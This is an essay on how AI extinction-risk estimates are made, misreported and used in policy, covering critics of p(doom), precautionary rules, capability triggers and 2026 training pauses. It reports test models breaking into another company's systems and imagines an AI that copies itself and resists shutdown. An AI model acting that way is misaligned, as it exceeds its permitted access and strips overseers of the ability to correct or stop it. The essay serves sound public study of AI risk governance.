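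The definitions also lead people to misread estimates. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century includes futures in which people survive, but Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting it as the chance of extinction. Leigh does the same in his lecture, where he defines extinction as "no survivors" and then cites Ord's figure. Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's 10% for AI as the chance of an event that kills at least five billion people, although it also includes a permanent loss of control that people survive. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. This is sensible advice for forecasters, and the 2022 tournament partly followed it by defining catastrophe and extinction in terms of deaths.

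Narayanan and Kapoor make a related criticism using research by their Princeton colleague Shazeda Ahmed and others on the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, or how its members come to believe things. Ahmed and her colleagues describe a close-knit community in which producing knowledge and building the community go together. Narayanan and Kapoor think this helps explain why its members rely so much on forecasting, while most scientists rely on practices such as peer review. Beard and colleagues, who study existential risk, found that people in the field often repeat poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

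There is some evidence that the community discouraged criticism. Cremer and Kemp say that senior scholars tried to stop them from publishing an earlier version of their paper, partly for fear of offending effective altruist funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers they criticise, responded by offering to help fund more similar work.

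An insular community can easily make mistakes, but its insularity doesn't show which way the mistakes go. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the community exaggerates the danger and that governments should not restrict AI development. Cremer and Kemp complain that it has been too reluctant to stop dangerous technologies. They note that Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk but recommends research on making it safe and does not call for a moratorium. They also want the public to have much more say. Critics of that idea worry that assemblies and votes would favour familiar causes, when the point of studying unlikely catastrophes is to notice dangers that most people neglect.

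Cremer and Kemp's most practical warning is about the powers governments take when they are frightened. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the basis for mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war gave American presidents the power to launch nuclear weapons on their own authority. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Badly run governments may rely on such powers more, so the study doesn't prove that the powers cause deaths. Still, anyone who estimates the benefit of an emergency measure should include the chance that it outlasts the emergency.

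### The p(doom) dispute of 2026

These arguments reached a much larger audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Hubinger agreed with him and gave his estimate of more than 10%. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to do so. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that he also clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence that might emerge as AI systems improve themselves.

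Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains, as Valentine does, that most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. A column in The Irish Times also reported the figure as a 10% chance by 2030, whereas Hubinger had said within the next decade. If the risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the chance by mid-2030 would be only about 4%.

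Hubinger's other remarks were more useful to an official than his 10% estimate of the risk, which she can't check. She can ask Anthropic to show her its plan for controlling superintelligence, and a company without one will find it hard to explain why it should be allowed to continue.

Harford asks whether exchanging such figures is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or a good way to avoid them. He recalls planners at a computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take. Their forecast could have been accurate without showing that customers would buy laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. He also reports the first results of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. An official who reads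 only those figures would not learn how the deaths might happen or what could prevent them.

Véliz thinks the attention to these forecasts is dangerous because frightened people may hand power to those who promise to protect them. She warns against technology companies that sell protection from risks they are increasing. In the October preface to their reissued essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that p(doom) influences public debate and policy more than ever. They want officials to understand that the numbers don't come from a tested method. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and don't expect them to stop forecasting.

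### Deciding without a precise number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures meet this standard, since COVID-19 alone justifies them. Better computer security might meet it too, because ordinary criminals already do a great deal of damage.

The rule works well for choosing a first set of measures, but it becomes biased if governments adopt only the measures it selects. A safeguard whose only benefit is to prevent extinction does no good if the risk is negligible, so the rule excludes it however cheap it is. One reader of the essay suggested that policies should also do well if the risk is high. There may be no policy on AI development that meets both conditions, because a long pause looks wasteful if the risk is low and racing ahead looks reckless if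 it is high.

A precautionary rule forbids anything that might cause the worst outcome. One reason to apply such a rule to extinction is that nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards. But the precautions may have terrible outcomes too. Cremer and Kemp discuss a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. This could protect people from severe warming, but if a war or another disaster stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. A rule against any possible catastrophe would therefore forbid both spraying and not spraying. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should pass some test of plausibility before anyone devotes much effort to it. That would make precaution workable, but it would also require a rough judgement of probability.

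Governments and companies can also decide in advance what they will do if a particular event happens. Suppose the risk from AI is 0.1%, and a pause would cost $10 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk. By the table's figures, it isn't worth pausing now. But suppose there is also a 5% chance of a serious warning, such as an AI system that copies itself and resists shutdown, and that the risk would rise to 1% after it. Pausing only after the warning is clearly worthwhile, and its expected cost is $0.5 trillion. But half of the total risk lies in the cases where no warning comes, and this policy doesn't reduce that half.

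AI companies have written triggers of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches its "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without much human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when told only what to achieve. Experts who disagree about whether a model meets this definition can test the model, but they can't test for the probability that it will end the world.

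### What stopped the training runs

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it meant to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused because models it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. OpenAI also said that rapid progress in its research had made stronger safeguards more urgent.

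OpenAI justified the pause with an incident and a capability threshold, not a probability of extinction. It held back its largest training run for longer, and says it restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, Anthropic froze and overhauled parts of its reinforcement learning system after finding that its checks could not keep up with the new training environments it was creating. After OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public.

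Worries about extinction still played a part. Companies wrote rules about dangerous capabilities before any model had them, because people had imagined what such models might do. But those people didn't have to agree on the probability of extinction. Someone who puts it at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both see why a company should stop when its models break into other people's computers.

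Short pauses are also an easy test. OpenAI lost a few weeks on some of its work and gained better protection for its own systems, so it might have made the same choice if it cared only about its business. A company would lose far more by pausing for several years, and if it paused alone, its competitors would catch up.

The triggers also depend on the companies that set them. OpenAI was cautious in acting when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it was applying its own rules to its own model. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it weakened that promise in February 2026, about six months before the pauses at OpenAI. A government could make such triggers binding and have outsiders check them, but it would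 then be restricting companies by law, and would owe them and the public an explanation of why it chose that threshold.
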